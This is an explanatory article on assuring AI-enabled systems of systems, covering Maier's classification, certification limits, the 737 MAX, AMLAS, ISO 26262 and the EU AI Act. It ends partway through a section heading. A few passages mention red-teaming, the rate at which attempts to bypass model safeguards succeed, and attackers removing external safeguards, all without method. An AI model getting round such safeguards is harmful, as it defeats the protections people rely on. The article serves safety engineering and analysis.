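# System-of-systems assurance for AI-enabled systems: people, AI components and their interactions

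## What a system of systems is, and what it means to assure one

A system of systems is a group of systems that form a whole but each work, and are managed, independently of it. The Internet is an example, since it consists of separately run networks that would each still be useful to their owners without the others. A building site where several firms' machines share the roads can be another. Assurance means giving justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as acceptable safety. System-of-systems assurance tries to give that confidence about the whole, including its operators, any AI components and the interactions between its parts, when no single organisation made it or runs it.

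Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that examines head scans for bleeding and moves suspected bleeds to the top of the radiologists' reading list. In use, the tool misses one bleed in twenty, as its supplier said it would. The radiologists read from the top of the list, as the hospital told them to, and the rota provides enough readers for an ordinary evening. On a crowded evening, a patient whose bleed the tool missed waits four hours behind flagged scans, many of them false alarms within the supplier's stated rate. Before the hospital bought the tool, the department read scans in order of arrival, and someone would have opened that scan within an hour. The patient comes to harm even though the tool, the readers and the rota all performed as specified.

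### The basic vocabulary

A rented house with an old gas boiler illustrates each term. The heating is a system, a set of parts organised to do a job: boiler, pump, pipes, flue and thermostat. The pump is a component because it has no purpose or management of its own here, and a trained model inside a product is a component for the same reason. The environment is everything outside the boundary the analyst draws around the system, including the weather, the tenants and the kitchen with its extractor fan. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some conditions of its environment. A carbon monoxide leak from the boiler is a hazard even when the house is empty, and it causes harm when somebody is at home.

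Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that arises from interactions between its parts and is not visible in any part alone. For example, some older boilers take their air from the room and rely on the warm draught up the flue to carry the fumes away. A strong extractor fan in a well-sealed kitchen can reverse that draught and pull the fumes into the room. An engineer who tests each appliance with the other switched off will find nothing wrong with either.

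Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that an item meets stated requirements. A test house that examines the boiler model and passes it against a published standard has certified the boiler, but not the kitchen. Assurance is broader. The gas engineer who runs the boiler and fan together, fits an alarm and keeps the readings gives the landlord grounds for confidence about this particular house. A safety case presents such grounds as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The landlord's safety case would start from the claim that tenants can safely sleep there this winter and support it with an argument based on the engineer's readings. Bates, Bate and McDermid, in *High Level Organization of Safety Arguments*, similarly describe the safety case as a reasoned argument that draws on identified evidence.

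The British Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* explains that the safety case regime makes the operator, who understands the system, responsible for identifying and managing the risks of the activity. This is sensible when there is one operator, but when there are six, each of whom understands one part, it is much less clear who is responsible for the whole.

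### Maier's test

The field takes its usual test for such arrangements from Mark Maier's *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998). Maier, an engineer at the Aerospace Corporation in the United States, began with a difficulty in the phrase itself. On the standard engineering definition a personal computer is a system, but so is its disk drive, which would make every computer a system of systems and leave the term with nothing to distinguish. A separate class is worth having, he argued, only if its members call for different design, development or operation. He found that difference in arrangements with two properties:

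- Operational independence: if someone took the whole apart, the constituent systems could each go on doing useful work for their own customers.
- Managerial independence: the constituents do in fact run that way. Separate organisations acquire them, and they keep an existence of their own while they take part in the whole.

His main example is air defence. A single missile fails the test because its motor, body and sensor are useless on their own. A network of radars, missile batteries and command centres passes if no single authority buys and commands them all, but it would fail if one body acquired and ran everything and removed the redundancy that lets each element fight alone. The result is the same whether the equipment covers hundreds of square miles or sits on one warship.

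Textbooks usually add three further characteristics: geographical distribution, emergent behaviour and evolutionary development, which means that the whole is never finished and changes as its members do. *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in SEBoK, the online guide to the systems engineering body of knowledge, credits all five characteristics to Maier's 1998 article. But that article contains no such list, and in it Maier argues that geographical distribution is the wrong way to classify. *Agent Based Modeling the Emergent Behavior of a System of Systems* traces the five to his 1996 conference paper. The date matters little, since the SEBoK article also treats all five as characteristics but only the two kinds of independence as decisive.

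Maier's evidence is a handful of cases examined in retrospect, and he conceded that nobody builds large systems twice to compare methods. In one of these cases, the International Space Station, national space agencies developed the parts largely independently, but the parts depend closely on one another in orbit. One Russian component had to keep the whole station in orbit, and NASA had limited influence over whether that component would arrive on schedule, or at all. The station's parts had much managerial independence but very little operational independence. In Maier's view, systems that meet only one of these two criteria are typically troubled. They also cause trouble for anyone who has to assure them, because other organisations hold the evidence and the system cannot work without their parts.

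### Four types, and the authority that each leaves

Maier sorted systems of systems by the form of managerial control into directed, collaborative and virtual types, but warned that the evidence for these divisions was much weaker than the evidence for the test itself. The US Department of Defense's 2008 *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* adds an acknowledged type, between directed and collaborative. An international standard now includes all four.

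The types matter to assurance because they differ in what one party can require of another. According to SEBoK's *Architecting Approaches for Systems of Systems*, the owner of a directed system of systems may have the authority and money to demand changes to the constituents. In acknowledged and collaborative ones, the constituents' owners decide whether to make such changes. The right-hand column of the table applies this reasoning to whoever must assure the whole.

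| Type | Who runs the whole | Example | What the assurer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central management, for set purposes; constituents can work alone but normally serve the whole | Most air defence networks | Require evidence and changes; stop operation |
| Acknowledged | A designated manager with objectives and resources; constituents keep their own owners, goals and funding | Disaster response under a named coordinator | Pay for analysis of the whole; negotiate for evidence and changes |
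| Collaborative | The members, by more or less voluntary agreement on purposes | The Internet | Publish standards; help to shut out members who ignore them |
| Virtual | Nobody, and the members share no agreed purpose | The World Wide Web, a national economy | Observe; answer for one's own constituent |

Mistaking one type of system of systems for another is a practical danger. Maier warned that builders who mistake a collaborative arrangement for a directed one have less control than they believe and depend on cooperation across administrative boundaries that is not reliable. For example, a safety argument may depend on a supplier giving notice before it changes its software. Somebody can enforce this in a directed arrangement, but in a collaborative one it holds for as long as the supplier benefits from doing it, so the argument should include a reason to expect that benefit.

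A system of systems can also change type. The Internet began under the direction of a US defence research agency and later became collaborative. Most real cases mix the types, as the SEBoK notes, and many are not recognised as systems of systems until something makes them important.

In *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, the software engineer Ian Sommerville accepts the general scheme but doubts that anyone holds the authority that "directed" implies, because management is always partly negotiation. He would classify systems of systems by governance, which sets goals, policies and constraints, and treat management, which carries them out, separately. His three types are organisational systems of systems, which one company governs; federated ones, in which a voluntary body of all the owners makes binding decisions; and coalitions, which have no formal governance. This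 scheme is useful for assurance because it directs attention to whether a body exists that could accept a safety case for the whole. Sommerville adds that such bodies take a long time to set up.

Where authority over the constituent systems is limited, most of what an assurer can specify is at the interfaces between them. Maier wrote that the interfaces are the architecture of a system of systems, and repeated an older rule of thumb that they offer the greatest leverage and pose the greatest dangers. But the owner of one constituent can promise only what the services beneath it support. In Maier's account of early Internet telephony, developers launched it without help from the operators of the underlying networks, but could not guarantee call quality because the protocols beneath did not bound delay and error rate together.

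But interface rules are not enough for safety, because one constituent's protective measure often works only if another's does. For example, a hauler's emergency stop protects the crew behind it only if the vehicle that follows also brakes. *Holistic Assurance Case for System-of-Systems* therefore calls for an assurance case that makes these dependencies explicit, while letting each owner protect its proprietary information and change its product independently. Because constituents may withdraw, the case must also cover the system that remains after one leaves.

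### Three arrangements put to the test

A lane-keeping feature in a single car is a system with components rather than a system of systems, because it fails both tests. Its camera, trained model and steering motor do nothing useful apart, and one manufacturer is responsible for them all, whoever made them. It can still produce emergent behaviour, and *Safety, complexity and automated driving*, by Burton, McDermid and colleagues, extends safety assurance for automated driving for that reason. If the analyst widens the view to road traffic, the result is a system of systems whose constituents include the car with its driver, other cars and a publicly run signal network. A live map service that another firm runs for many customers would also be a constituent rather than a component.

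The hospital with its bought-in tool is harder to classify. The classification depends on the contract and the staff rota much more than on the model's design. If the hospital installs a fixed version and decides when to update it, the tool is a component of the hospital's own system, much like a purchased scanner. If the supplier hosts the tool for a hundred hospitals and changes it on its own schedule, the supplier and the hospital are separately managed. In that case, a department keeps its operational independence if it could go back to reading in order of arrival tomorrow, but loses it if it has cut its evening staff because the tool now sorts the list. It is then in the same position as the space station, although nobody decided that it should be.

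A site where one firm's excavators load another's automated haulers while a third firm's drones survey the ground is clearly a system of systems, because every machine can do useful work on other sites and every owner maintains and updates its own machines. The type depends on the agreements between the firms. The system is directed if a site owner commands all the machines, acknowledged if a coordinator has a budget but no power over the firms' equipment, and collaborative if the firms choose to adopt a shared protocol. If vehicles from two neighbouring sites simply meet on a public road, with no common purpose, the system is virtual.

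### Where the people stand

People can be modelled in different ways, and the choice affects who has to produce evidence about them. A driver is usually part of a constituent system, because car and driver join the traffic together, so the evidence about the car has to cover what drivers do with it. A person is a controller when the analysis focuses on the instructions they give and the feedback they receive. In the quarry example from the University of York's *Controlling interactions with other systems*, a site operator monitors the haulers from a control room, and an analyst would ask what the screens show and what the operator can still stop. A person who isn't managed by any organisation in the system of systems, such as a self-employed surveyor who works on several sites, is a constituent in their own right. The travellers in the road-information schemes that Maier discussed are close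 to this, because the schemes depended on individuals volunteering their data and choosing their own routes.

The same job can make someone a part, a controller or a constituent. A radiologist on the hospital's staff is part of the department when we ask how many scans it can read in an evening, and a controller when we ask whether anyone overrules the tool. If the hospital sends its overflow to freelance readers who work from home for several hospitals, each freelancer is a constituent, and the hospital can't simply order them to retrain.

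Part of the interface also consists of assumptions that people share. Maier observed that in air defence, the rules by which units pass information and decide their own actions are contained partly in equipment and manuals, and partly in assumptions that operators share because they trained together. A hospital that replaces half its readers may therefore change an interface even if its machines stay the same.

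### The strict and the loose sense

Many writers use "system of systems" more broadly, for any large mixture of people, organisations and technology. The older name for such a mixture, considered as one system, is a socio-technical system. Even standards mix the two ideas. *Systems and software engineering — Taxonomy of systems of systems* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2019) introduces the field as a discipline for "large and persistent sociotechnical systems", with corporations and cities among the examples. Its formal definition is narrower and requires each constituent to have its own development, management, goals and resources. KAIST, the South Korean technical university, reproduces a wording from the SEBoK guide that requires a system of systems to show only a majority of Maier's five characteristics. Read literally, that wording would include an arrangement that is dispersed, evolves and shows emergent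 behaviour but has a single owner and no independent parts.

One argument for the broad usage is that the number of owners is no guide to whether interactions are dangerous. The patient in the opening example would have come to the same harm if the hospital had written the tool itself. The SEBoK adds that most systems of systems are now thought to be collaborative or virtual, often without official recognition, and that researchers increasingly study them as socio-technical and adaptive. An analyst who looks at interactions only after listing the independent owners will miss a good deal. Even Maier, who was defining the term "system of systems", disliked it and thought "collaborative systems" would be clearer.

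In the strict sense, each constituent of a system of systems has its own owner and its own life cycle, and an assurer has to plan around both. Each owner has users and business interests to serve besides the whole. A constituent may have entered service for another purpose, its data may mean something slightly different in their original context, and it will keep changing on a schedule that the others do not set. The assurer also has to plan for the lack of a single authority that can compel all the owners to hand over evidence, pay for a test of the whole or withdraw a part that has become unsafe. None of these conditions follows from the presence of people and organisations. A hospital that owns and runs everything it uses is thoroughly socio-technical, but its chief executive can order all three of these actions.

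The strict sense is therefore more useful for assurance, although independence is a matter of degree and some cases, such as the hosted hospital tool, are borderline. From here on, "system of systems" means an arrangement whose constituents are at least largely independent in both operation and management. "Socio-technical system" means people, organisations and technology together, whoever owns them. An arrangement of any size with one owner and no independent parts is a "system".

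## What certifying a component or a model shows, and what it leaves open

People who assure a system of systems usually start with evidence that other organisations have produced about its parts. The hospital that bought the scan-reading tool relied on the supplier's statement that the tool misses one bleed in twenty, instead of testing the model.

To support such a statement, engineers normally first write a specification, a list of requirements precise enough to test, for example that the tool must flag at least 95% of bleeds above a given size. They then verify the tool against the specification by testing it on scans with known diagnoses, analysing its design or, for small pieces of software, using mathematical proof. If the tool passes, an authorised body can issue a certificate. The certificate comes with conditions of use, for example that the hospital uses certain scanners, scans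 only adults and has a radiologist eventually read every scan.

Certification shows that a component meets its requirements if certain conditions hold. Somebody else still has to show that those conditions hold in a particular place and that the requirements were the right ones. In the hospital, every condition held and the tool met its specification, but the patient was harmed because no requirement limited how long an unflagged scan could wait.

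### The eight steps of critical-systems engineering

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) places this work within a longer, eight-step process for engineering a system such as an autopilot. The last column of the table applies the paper's reasoning to a company that develops a general AI model without knowing where its customers will use it.

| Step | What the engineers do | Can the model's developer do it alone? |
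|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Describe the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how they fail, and the people involved | No, because the use is unknown |
| 2. System requirements | State what the system should achieve, such as holding altitude within a range | Only in general terms |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Look for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as an uncommanded dive | No, apart from dangers common to almost all uses |
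| 4. Safety requirements | Set limits and failure rates, such as that no single fault may cause a catastrophe | No, for the same reason |
| 5. Requirements validation | Check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, including those that the safety measures introduce | No |
| 6. System specification | Design how the system will work, and report any new dangers | In part, but nobody knows in detail how a learned model works |
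| 7. Verification | Show that the design and the finished system satisfy the safety requirements | In part, mostly by testing |
| 8. Assurance case | Argue from all of this that the system is safe enough to operate | Only for claims about the model |

All learned components are difficult to specify and verify, because their engineers cannot trace their behaviour back to a design. General models have the further problem that the steps from environment to requirements validation depend on a use that the model's developer has not chosen. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the developers of each application must carry out those steps, and that model developers can usefully ask which general claims about the model would help application developers most.

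They also write that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, although the industry relies mainly on code reviews, static analysis and testing. They attribute all the failures to requirements validation, and through it to the earlier steps or to the organisations involved, and they cite the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX as a typical example. The claim makes sense only for accidents that began in the design of an aircraft's systems. If it is even roughly right, aviation has become very good at checking components against requirements but still sometimes gets the requirements wrong.

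Bloomfield and Rushby use the same reasoning to explain how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats software. The FAA certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but it does not certify software separately. It considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane, because the hazards are in the airplane's surroundings and not in the code. Software must still have general qualities such as disciplined coding and thorough testing, just as the metal in a part must be sound. Bloomfield and Rushby find that much of the discussion of AI assurance concerns such general qualities and leaves out the hazards of any actual use.

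### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly and the crews lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

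The software met its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the case as an extreme example of a typical failure, in which the engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and the hazards of one faulty sensor. Testing the code more thoroughly against its specification would not have revealed that omission.

Boeing's safety assessment also depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement within seconds, treat it like a known fault in the tail's trim and switch off the electric trim. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had checked this in a simulator by producing the movement alone, without the sensor failure that would cause it. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and conflicting indications of speed and altitude, so the crews had to make sense of several alarms at once. The Lion Air pilots'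 manuals did not mention MCAS.

In effect, a condition of using the software was that crews respond promptly. These crews worked for other companies, and nobody had shown that they could do this under realistic conditions.

### AMLAS: a safety case for a learned component

The most detailed public method for assuring a learned component is AMLAS, which stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set it out at the University of York. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through an example in which a self-driving car has to recognise stop signs in video. The method has six stages:

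1. **Scoping.** The team takes the safety requirements for the whole car and works out the detector's share. The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the video frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. It must report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
2. **Requirements for the model.** The team translates these into something it can measure on a model. Here it uses mean average precision, a single score that combines missed, false and misplaced signs, and requires at least 0.90. The score must hold up in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.
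3. **Data.** The team specifies and collects data for training and testing. It has to show that the data are relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled, balanced and complete.
4. **Learning.** The team trains many candidate models, chooses one that gives the best trade-off between missed and false signs, and keeps a log of its reasons.
5. **Verification.** Testing takes place independently of development, on data that played no part in training. The data include more hard cases than normal driving would, such as a half-hidden sign on a dark, foggy day. The team also finds out how thick the fog has to be before the model fails its requirement.
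6. **Deployment.** The team records its assumptions about hardware, sensors and supporting software, checks them and tests the model again in place. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter version of the model that stores its numbers less precisely, so the team has to show that the lighter version still meets the requirements.

At each stage the team also fills in a standard piece of argument, and together these pieces form a safety case for the component. Unlike a bare accuracy figure, the safety case lets a reader trace the 0.90 back to the stopping distance of a car and dispute any step in between.

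Whether these figures are safe depends on the rest of the car. If the camera delivers 30 frames a second, a false-detection rate just under 1% allows a phantom stop sign about every three seconds. This is harmless if the decision software waits for several frames to agree, but dangerous if it brakes at the first one. If the misses allowed by the 95% detection rate are scattered, the car will still see each sign many times as it approaches. But if the team counts the frames from all signs together, a detector could reach 95% while missing one sign in twenty completely, perhaps because of a low sun. Paterson and colleagues therefore derive the figures from the frame rate and from what the decision software does with each detection. If another firm replaces that software, the evidence for the unchanged detector may no longer apply.

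In the argument, Hawkins and colleagues also explicitly assume that the safety process for the whole system has given the component the right requirements, and they leave the proof to that system's safety case. If MCAS had been a learned component, its developers could have produced a flawless AMLAS case and the aircraft would still have crashed.

AMLAS accounts for people through the same assumption. Under the 2021 guidance, analysts should consider any person who oversees the component or takes over when it fails, and allow for automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid despite contrary evidence. A cancer-screening model may be given a less strict target because a clinician independently checks its output. If clinicians come to rely on the model, that target is too lenient, and the model's test results won't show the problem.

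Some hazards appear only in use. Paterson and colleagues report having to revisit the hazard analysis after deployment in an AMLAS case for a tool that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. One of the new hazards was that the tool could correctly find cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue on the map. This result would count as a success if diagnoses were scored only as right or wrong.

Other teams have applied the method to wildfire alerts and to treatment advice for sepsis. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), by Borg and colleagues, presents an independent AMLAS case for a pedestrian emergency brake and describes a process that yields 34 separate pieces of safety evidence. These cases show that teams can carry out the method, but not that products developed with it have fewer accidents, and Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating its effectiveness. They focus mainly on models trained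 on labelled examples for perception and prediction, not on large language models, and say that users must combine AMLAS with guidance for the whole system, such as York's SACE. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy is less careful on its web page for prospective users, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, where it promises assurance that the autonomous system itself will perform safely.

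### The safety element out of context

AMLAS needs a known system to start from, and a supplier that sells the same part to many manufacturers has no such system. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, allows such a supplier to develop the part as a "safety element out of context". In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues explain the procedure and apply it to software that positions the lifting arms of two construction machines.

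The supplier assumes what it does not know about the part's context, including the hazards, the safety measures elsewhere in the vehicle and the design around the part. It derives requirements from these assumptions, then builds and verifies the part as usual. It cannot develop a complete vehicle function this way, because such a function has no meaning without a vehicle. According to *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), a guide from the testing company Intertek, the customer receives the assumptions, the requirements, the safety analyses and a safety manual on how to install, configure and test the part.

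The remaining work falls to the system integrator, the firm that builds the part into a vehicle. Microchip, a chip maker, states in its *Abbreviations and Definitions* that the integrator is responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption of use. If an assumption does not fit the new vehicle, the integrator has to analyse the impact (*Certify the Uncertified*, 2022). A part with many settings also means more work for the supplier, which should verify every possible configuration or argue why it need not (*A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage*, 2024).

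This division of work is sound as long as the list of assumptions is complete. Šljivo and colleagues propose writing the list as contracts, which pair what a component guarantees with what it needs from its surroundings. "Strong" contracts must hold everywhere, while "weak" ones describe behaviour specific to certain contexts. An integrator can check one contract against another, but will have difficulty with an assumption that nobody recorded. Šljivo and colleagues give the example of two related components whose timing depends on the settings of the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, although only one of the contracts mentions these settings. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends an explicit argument that the assumptions are complete, since a firm can follow a standard's procedure for finding them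 without explaining why it should have found them all.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, doubt that the approach saves much work. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or motors to the rear wheels only. These layouts have different hazards because a fault in a motor that drives one wheel can pull the car sideways, while a fault in one that drives a whole axle affects both sides. The supplier had to consider every layout, which they found more complex than analysing one real design. This example comes from a single project. The approach probably works better for a microcontroller, whose surroundings consist largely of voltages, temperatures and timing, and much worse for a general AI model.

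ISO 21448, a companion standard, extends the idea to parts that work as designed but have limited abilities, as is usual with AI. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains the process for a trajectory planner. The supplier documents the component's weaknesses, the conditions that trigger them and an assumed limit on how often they may occur, and the car maker then checks these against its own vehicle. An AI supplier that did the same would give its customers much more useful information than an average accuracy.

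All of this assumes an integrator with authority over the design. A car maker has this authority, and so does whoever runs a directed (centrally managed) system of systems. On a building site where several firms have only agreed to share a protocol, each machine may come with a good safety manual and a list of assumptions about the other machines, but no firm is responsible for comparing the lists, and each may later update its machine.

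### The rules for aviation and for AI in Europe

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as adapting established certification principles to machine learning rather than replacing them. Current certification requires developers to trace every software function to a documented requirement. This is difficult for a learned model because no programmer wrote its rules, so the authorities have to examine the training data and the model's limits as well.

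*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes an EASA concept paper as the agency's first usable guidance for Level 1 applications, in which the AI assists a human. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on a first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The distinction matters because approval applies to a particular version, and a retrained model may behave differently in ways nobody intended. Military & Aerospace Electronics expects manufacturers to start with narrow applications that engineers can verify thoroughly.

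The European Union's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes AI models from AI systems. Its recitals describe models as essential components of systems but not as systems on their own, because they need further parts such as a user interface. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it and tell the firms that build on it what it can and cannot do. The Act presumes "systemic risk" for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

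The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, has different duties. It must manage the risks of the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but most of those for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

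The Act thus makes someone who can know the context responsible for analysing it, much as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. But its duties apply to each system separately. A provider's technical documentation must describe how a high-risk system interacts with software and AI systems outside it, yet no party has to produce a safety argument for several providers' systems working together.

### Is safety a property of models?

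Aircraft and car engineers take for granted that safety is a property of a system in its setting. Developers of general AI models have often acted as if testing the model could establish safety. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that this is a mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about misuse. An email that asks someone to open a link before a deadline may be ordinary office correspondence or attempted fraud. The difference is in the linked page, which an attacker can always keep from the model. To prevent such fraud, a model would therefore have to refuse to write emails at all. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences, such as email scanners and lists of malicious sites, must be in the places where attackers use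 the outputs.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text. They first included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. Many developers make their models refuse all nudity anyway, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile trade-off. So restricting a model can be sensible even when it cannot distinguish good uses from bad ones.

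In his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment. He says that finding the best place takes skill and careful consideration, and that blanket statements in favour of either do not help.

The two essays partly answer different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask where one can judge whether something is safe, and O'Keefe asks where one can most usefully act. Most risks may be impossible to judge from the model alone even if changing the model is sometimes the easiest way to reduce them. Narayanan and Kapoor do not call testing or aligning models useless, so the remaining dispute is about how much effort each level deserves, which has to depend on the risk. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) suggests combining the levels by letting only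 verified users obtain outputs that could be used for good or harm. This would supply some of the missing context, but it is so far only a high-level proposal.

In the 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that language models added little to the danger of biological weapons because the information was already on the internet and the laboratory work was the hard part. This part of the essay is now dated, and any estimate of what a model adds needs new evidence for each generation of models. Their point about context does not depend on that argument. They also wanted testers to warn early of new capabilities, such as the automation of a complete cyberattack, and such warnings come from studying models.

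McDermid and colleagues distinguish "upstream" from "downstream" safety. Upstream safety concerns what a general model can do, and developers study it with benchmark tests and with red teams, whose members try to provoke harmful behaviour. Downstream safety concerns a product where it is used. For example, the same humanoid robot may need limits on its grip in a care home, where it handles frail people, and a reliable off switch in a factory, where the people at risk are maintenance staff.

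McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineers may aim for one dangerous failure in a million hours or fewer, while published attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeeded in tens of percent of cases. They add that whether such a figure is acceptable depends on the context of use, which the model developers' frameworks largely omit. They propose that upstream work describe the general ways models go wrong, so that downstream analysts can look for the consequences in a particular product. For example, models often perform worse on data that differ from their training data, so an analyst of a self-driving car would ask whether a move from France to Germany changes the road signs enough to matter. Nobody has yet worked out in detail how to link general failures to their consequences in a product, and McDermid and colleagues present this as a subject for research.

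In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) regard the alignment of opaque models as an intractable problem. They want engineers to treat AI components as untrusted and check them from outside while they run, and they want regulators to concentrate on the deployed system. External checks have a weakness when the checker must itself be an AI. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data probably share the same limitations, so they may fail together even if each has been tested individually.

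### The case for assuring components

Components and models still deserve a great deal of effort, partly because the evidence can be reused. If a hundred hospitals use the same scan-reading model, few will have the scans or staff to repeat its tests. Evidence can even be reused in another industry. *Assurance Benefits of ISO 26262 compliant Microcontrollers for safety-critical Avionics* (2018) examines how chips developed to the automotive standard could support safety-critical aircraft electronics. Aviation's verification record, if Bloomfield and Rushby are right about it, also suggests that component-level work can succeed almost completely at its own task.

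Responsibility is also clearer for a model, because one developer holds the training data, can change the model and can answer for the test results. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view that safety is a property of models, but they concede that it would make accountability relatively clear, whereas liability for misuse is messy on their own view. In a system of systems, nobody may perform a duty that everyone shares, and a thorough test by one identifiable company can be worth more than an analysis of the whole that no organisation has agreed to pay for.

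The most important reason for developers to test their models is that some capabilities are dangerous in almost any setting. Arguments that safety depends on context rely on a responsible integrator who knows the use and wants it to be safe. Someone who downloads a model to attack hospitals is their own integrator and will remove any external safeguard. If a model can carry out most of such an attack by itself, its developer can establish that without knowing the target, and the release decision may be the last chance anyone has to control the model. The same applies if thieves copy a model that its developer had kept behind safeguards. The developer's tests are therefore indispensable for this class of risk, even though they cannot show that any particular use is safe.

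Accidents in ordinary use, however, can involve parts that meet their specifications, as the harm to the hospital's patient and the crashes of the 737 MAX did. Better evidence about those parts would not have removed the danger. An assurer therefore needs evidence about both the components and the whole system, and needs someone to check that the conditions attached to each component's evidence hold in the whole system. The table compares what each level of evidence can contribute.

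| | Component or model | System in use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A part or a trained model, in a fixed version | The parts, people and organisations together, in a particular setting |
| Evidence | Tests against a specification, design analysis, red-team results, a list of assumptions | Hazard analysis, tests of the whole with its operators, records from service, component evidence whose conditions someone has checked |
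| Owner | The supplier or model developer | The integrator or operator; in a collaborative or virtual system of systems, possibly nobody |
| Validity | Wherever the conditions of use hold, until the part changes | In the setting analysed, until any part, procedure or workforce changes significantly |
| Blind spots | Wrong or missing requirements, unrecorded assumptions, people's reactions, interactions with other parts | The inner workings of bought-in parts, capabilities that matter outside the planned use, anything beyond too narrow a boundary |

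## Drawing the boundary around people, AI and organisations

A whole-system analysis can find only the hazards that involve something inside the boundary the analyst has drawn. If the analyst drew the boundary around only the hospital's scan-reading software, the study would cover missed bleeds and false alarms. The analyst would also have to include the reading list, the rota and the radiologists to see that a patient with an unflagged bleed might wait four hours.

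Bloomfield and Rushby identify narrow boundaries as one cause of failure in complex systems. Engineers consider only the equipment, or in AI only the algorithm, and leave out the people and organisations that deliver the service. Even engineers who consider people often follow guidance written for systems with trained operators. The users of AI products include the general public, who adapt to a product and find uses for it that its designers never planned. Bloomfield and Rushby also want the boundary to include how a supplier distributes updates. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide.

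The choice of boundary can change the model's target failure rate. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, failures in running a service use up part of its risk budget, the total risk that people will tolerate from it. Suppose an emergency line may mishandle at most ten urgent calls in ten thousand, and its network and servers account for six. The AI and the people who work with it can then mishandle at most four, but a team that looked at the AI alone would wrongly allow it ten.

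### A procedure in five steps

An analyst who starts from the product tends to accept the supplier's idea of where the system ends. It is safer to start from the harm and work back:

1. Name the losses. A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system refuse to accept, such as the death of a patient whom prompt treatment would have saved. Losses to staff and bystanders belong on the list too.
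2. Trace who and what could cause or prevent each loss. This includes people who act long beforehand, such as the manager who plans the rota and the engineer who sets the threshold for an alert.
3. Include whatever the responsible parties control or have to rely on. An ambulance service does not control the telephone network, but it cannot receive calls without it, so the analysis has to cover what happens when the network fails.
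4. Record everything else as assumptions about the environment. Each assumption needs an owner, and a sign by which that owner would notice that it had become false.
5. Go through the steps again when an assumption proves false, or when somebody changes a part, a procedure or a contract.

Step 3 mentions reliance as well as control because, in a system of systems, a boundary based on control alone would be too narrow. Each owner controls only its own constituent, so each would analyse that constituent and treat all the others as external conditions. Including what an owner merely relies on brings in things that nobody in the analysis can redesign. Their owners may refuse to supply any evidence, but the analyst can still work out what everyone else should do when those things fail.

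### Where STPA, SEIPS and SACE put the line

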